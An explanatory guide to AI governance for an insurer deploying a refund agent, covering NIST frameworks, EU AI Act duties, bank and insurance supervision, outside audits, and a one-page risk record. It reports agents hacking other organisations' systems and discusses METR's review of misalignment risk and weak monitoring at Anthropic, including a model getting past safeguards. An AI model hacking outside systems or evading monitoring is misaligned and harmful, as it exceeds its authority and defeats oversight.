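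The four functions in NIST's Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) fit almost any organisation. For the insurer, they mean naming a manager for the refund agent, listing the customers it could harm, running the 300 refunds and setting the payment limits. But the framework sets no limit on errors, so the insurer has to decide for itself whether one wrong refund in a hundred is acceptable.

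The uplift draft mainly interests people who worry about what AI adds to a criminal's abilities. But the insurer also measures uplift when it compares letters that clerks answered with and without the assistant. The insurer can borrow ideas from a draft, but it shouldn't promise in a contract to comply with one.

### What stays the same between versions

In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The 2026 draft has a new name, but NIST's diagram of it still shows govern, map, measure and manage. An insurer that filed its records under those headings in 2023 can probably keep them there.

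The documents on testing also agree on starting with the purpose of the test. AI 800-2 and the international guide do this, as does TEVV-Athlon, the draft method that NIST opened for comment in August. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), puts intent first in its list of what a test report should contain, followed by the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest.

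This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same group of agencies wrote these documents and drew on one another's drafts. It still helps with planning, because a purpose, a version, a method and a margin of error are likely to remain in the next edition, while a recommended benchmark might not.

### What the law asks of those who deploy a model

A company that uses a model is usually responsible for what the model tells its customers, even without a special law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but an insurer whose assistant gives a customer the wrong end date of a policy should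 expect to lose the same argument.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. The insurer built its own letter-answering assistant around a rented model, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while the supplier is the provider of the model. If the insurer had bought a finished product, it would be only a deployer.

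| Date | What begins to apply | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways | Everyone |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Model suppliers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those models, and a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Model suppliers; providers of systems that deal directly with people |
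| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of those systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Mostly manufacturers |

The rules for listed high-risk uses were due in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products in August 2027. In May, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone both to the dates in the table. Since the dates have already moved once, the insurer's lawyer should check the current text before anyone relies on them.

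In insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover. Answering letters and refunding car premiums aren't on the list, so the insurer's main new duty is to make sure customers know when they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If somebody began using the assistant to help price life policies, the insurer would have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and assess the effect on people's rights before starting. It would also take on the heavier duties of a provider.

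Training an open-weight model on old letters would not normally make the insurer a provider of the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rough guide, a company becomes a provider when its extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Commission's new powers apply to the supplier. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, after their agents had hacked other organisations' systems. If the Commission restricted a model the insurer uses, the insurer would need its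 fallback. The insurer can also ask its supplier for documentation, which the Act requires suppliers to give companies that build systems on their models.

### How bank regulators handled it

American bank regulators have supervised mathematical models for decades, but their latest general guidance does not cover language models. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), issued in April by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers the development, validation and monitoring of models used for jobs such as credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

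Examiners still asked about AI after the April guidance. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by early July, regulators were questioning banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in every routine examination. A bank that had read the guidance as permission to do nothing would have struggled to answer.

In the autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. It has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC expects to update it regularly. Examiners are supposed to fit it into a bank's existing risk management rather than treat AI as a new category of risk.

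The OCC's most useful principle for the insurer is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents for staff. By the same reasoning, the insurer's refund agent needs tighter control than its letter-drafting assistant, even if both use the same model.

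In the United States, the insurer would answer to state insurance regulators, not bank regulators. Many of those regulators have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers should keep a written programme for governing AI, including AI they buy from others. The bank framework is still worth reading because it suggests questions an examiner might ask.

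### What an outside auditor can add

The insurer can test its own assistant, but it can't see how a supplier trains its models or monitors them for misbehaviour. An outside auditor with access can check some of this. The audit report is most useful when the auditor chose the tests, saw evidence the supplier keeps from the public, and doesn't depend on the supplier for future work.

More such reports should appear soon. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September.

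Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, each auditor and client will have to agree on what counts as adequate, so two "clean" reports might mean different things. One advantage of hiring auditors first is that people who have already looked at the companies' controls may help write better standards. A buyer shouldn't treat news that a supplier has hired an auditor as an audit result.

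When an audit report appears, the insurer can check it against the Canadian list. The most important item is the exact version of the model audited, because an audit of an earlier version may not cover the one for sale. The report should also name whoever paid for the audit. ISED accepts that auditors may have to withhold dangerous details or secret test questions, and suggests giving more detail to governments and developers than to the public. Withholding this material protects the tests, but leaves the insurer relying on the auditor's judgement.

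NIST's blind tests may eventually offer a second kind of outside check. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to expand them in four phases.

### A conclusion that can expire with the next model

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is a good example of what an outsider can and can't establish. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend.

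METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, it also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

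That makes the review more useful than a simple "low risk", because a reader can see which premise carries the weight. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards. The risk is then

P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(gets past safeguards, if it tries).

Suppose evaluators put the first probability at 1% and can show only that each of the other two is below 50%. Multiplying them puts the risk below 0.25%. If the next model raises the first probability to 40%, the same evidence shows only that the risk is below 10%, even though the training and safeguards are as good as before. These numbers are invented, but any argument that depends mostly on what a model can't do will weaken in this way as models improve.

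A model's abilities can change a lot between two reviews. Between July and November, for example, the score of Anthropic's Fable models on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more than doubled. Freelance work is a poor measure of the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the increase does suggest that somebody should check the premise again for every major release.

The same distinction applies to the refund agent. If it has never sent money to the wrong account, that may be because it didn't know how, because it behaved well, or because the payment tool accepts no account number. A more capable model could remove the first reason, and a differently trained one could remove the second. The third holds for any model as long as the software works, so the insurer should write down which reason it is relying on.

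### Whether to set standards now or wait

People who want to wait can point out that a standard written in 2023 would have aged badly. It would probably have specified an exam with an answer key, which is of little use for testing agents. If a law written in 2024 had required suppliers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, they would still be reporting them long after OpenAI concluded that the test was contaminated. Official rules can last much longer than the technology they cover, as the 2011 bank guidance did.

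A bad standard can also divert effort. A writer for Corporate Compliance Insights, commenting on NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, describes organisations that become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. ISED similarly warns that overly rigid requirements for reports could encourage gaming.

The opposing argument is that buyers are using these systems now. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is less informative than it sounds, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. But a small firm that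 suffers a loss can't wait for the research to mature, and without rules the supplier decides what to disclose.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules either. By the time the rules arrive, buyers may depend on the technology too much to change it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators also learn little while they wait unless someone has to report what goes wrong. The exclusion of generative AI from the bank guidance can be read both ways. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the agencies left it out because it was changing too quickly for a fixed framework, and that banks still had to govern it.

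There is little evidence either way about whether AI standards work. A report for NIST only sketches a possible way to find out whether a standard meets its goals.

The case for waiting is strongest for rules that name a particular test or passing score. There is much less reason to delay requiring suppliers to state the version tested, give the margin of error, keep logs and report incidents, because none of these duties depends on the current generation of models. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include some similar measures, though they are voluntary. But if a rule requires only "appropriate testing", a supplier can choose a test that makes its model look good, and a small firm may not know how much testing is enough. Requiring disclosure now and reviewing any named methods every year seems the better compromise, since outsiders could at least see which test a supplier had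 chosen.

### A one-page record

The insurer can't tell which of these drafts will become final, but it can keep a record that would be useful under all of them. The system's owner should limit the record to one page and attach the details. For the refund agent on 8 January 2027, when the new model takes over all the work, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund unused premiums on cancelled policies and write to the customer. No pricing and no decisions on claims |
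| Version | Claude Opus 5.5, with its exact version name, provider and settings; prompt 2.0.0; version numbers of the harness and payment tool |
| Tests | 300 different refunds with none wrong, so the error rate could still be about 1%; two weeks of parallel running; the insurer's own staff ran and marked both |
| Limits | $500 per policy without approval and $25,000 in any 24 hours, both enforced by the payment service. Not tested: handwritten letters, letters not in English, disputes over several letters |
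| Owner | A named manager and a deputy. Any clerk may stop the tool |
| Expiry | 8 April 2027, or sooner if one of the events below occurs |

The record needs more than an expiry date, because the model could change the day after the owner signs. But if every small change cancelled the whole record, staff would soon stop reporting changes. The second half of the page therefore lists which parts of the record each event invalidates.

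| Event | What expires | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, provider or reasoning setting | The test results, and the checks on filters and clerks' review | Repeat them all on the new configuration |
| A new prompt or tool | Results for the tasks it affects | Rerun those tests and, after a tool change, try again to break the payment limits |
| New policy terms or a new kind of insurance | Results for letters about them | Add letters with newly agreed outcomes |
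| A persistent drift alarm or a serious incident | The assumption that the live system performs as it did in the tests | Find the cause and retest before renewing the record |
| A higher payment limit or less human review | The worst-case loss and the owner's approval | Recalculate the loss and ask the owner to approve it again |
| A new use for the system | The stated purpose and the legal assessment | Check the law first, then design new tests |
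| A new law or final standard | The claim that the record complies, though the test results still stand | Compare the record with the new text and fill any gaps |
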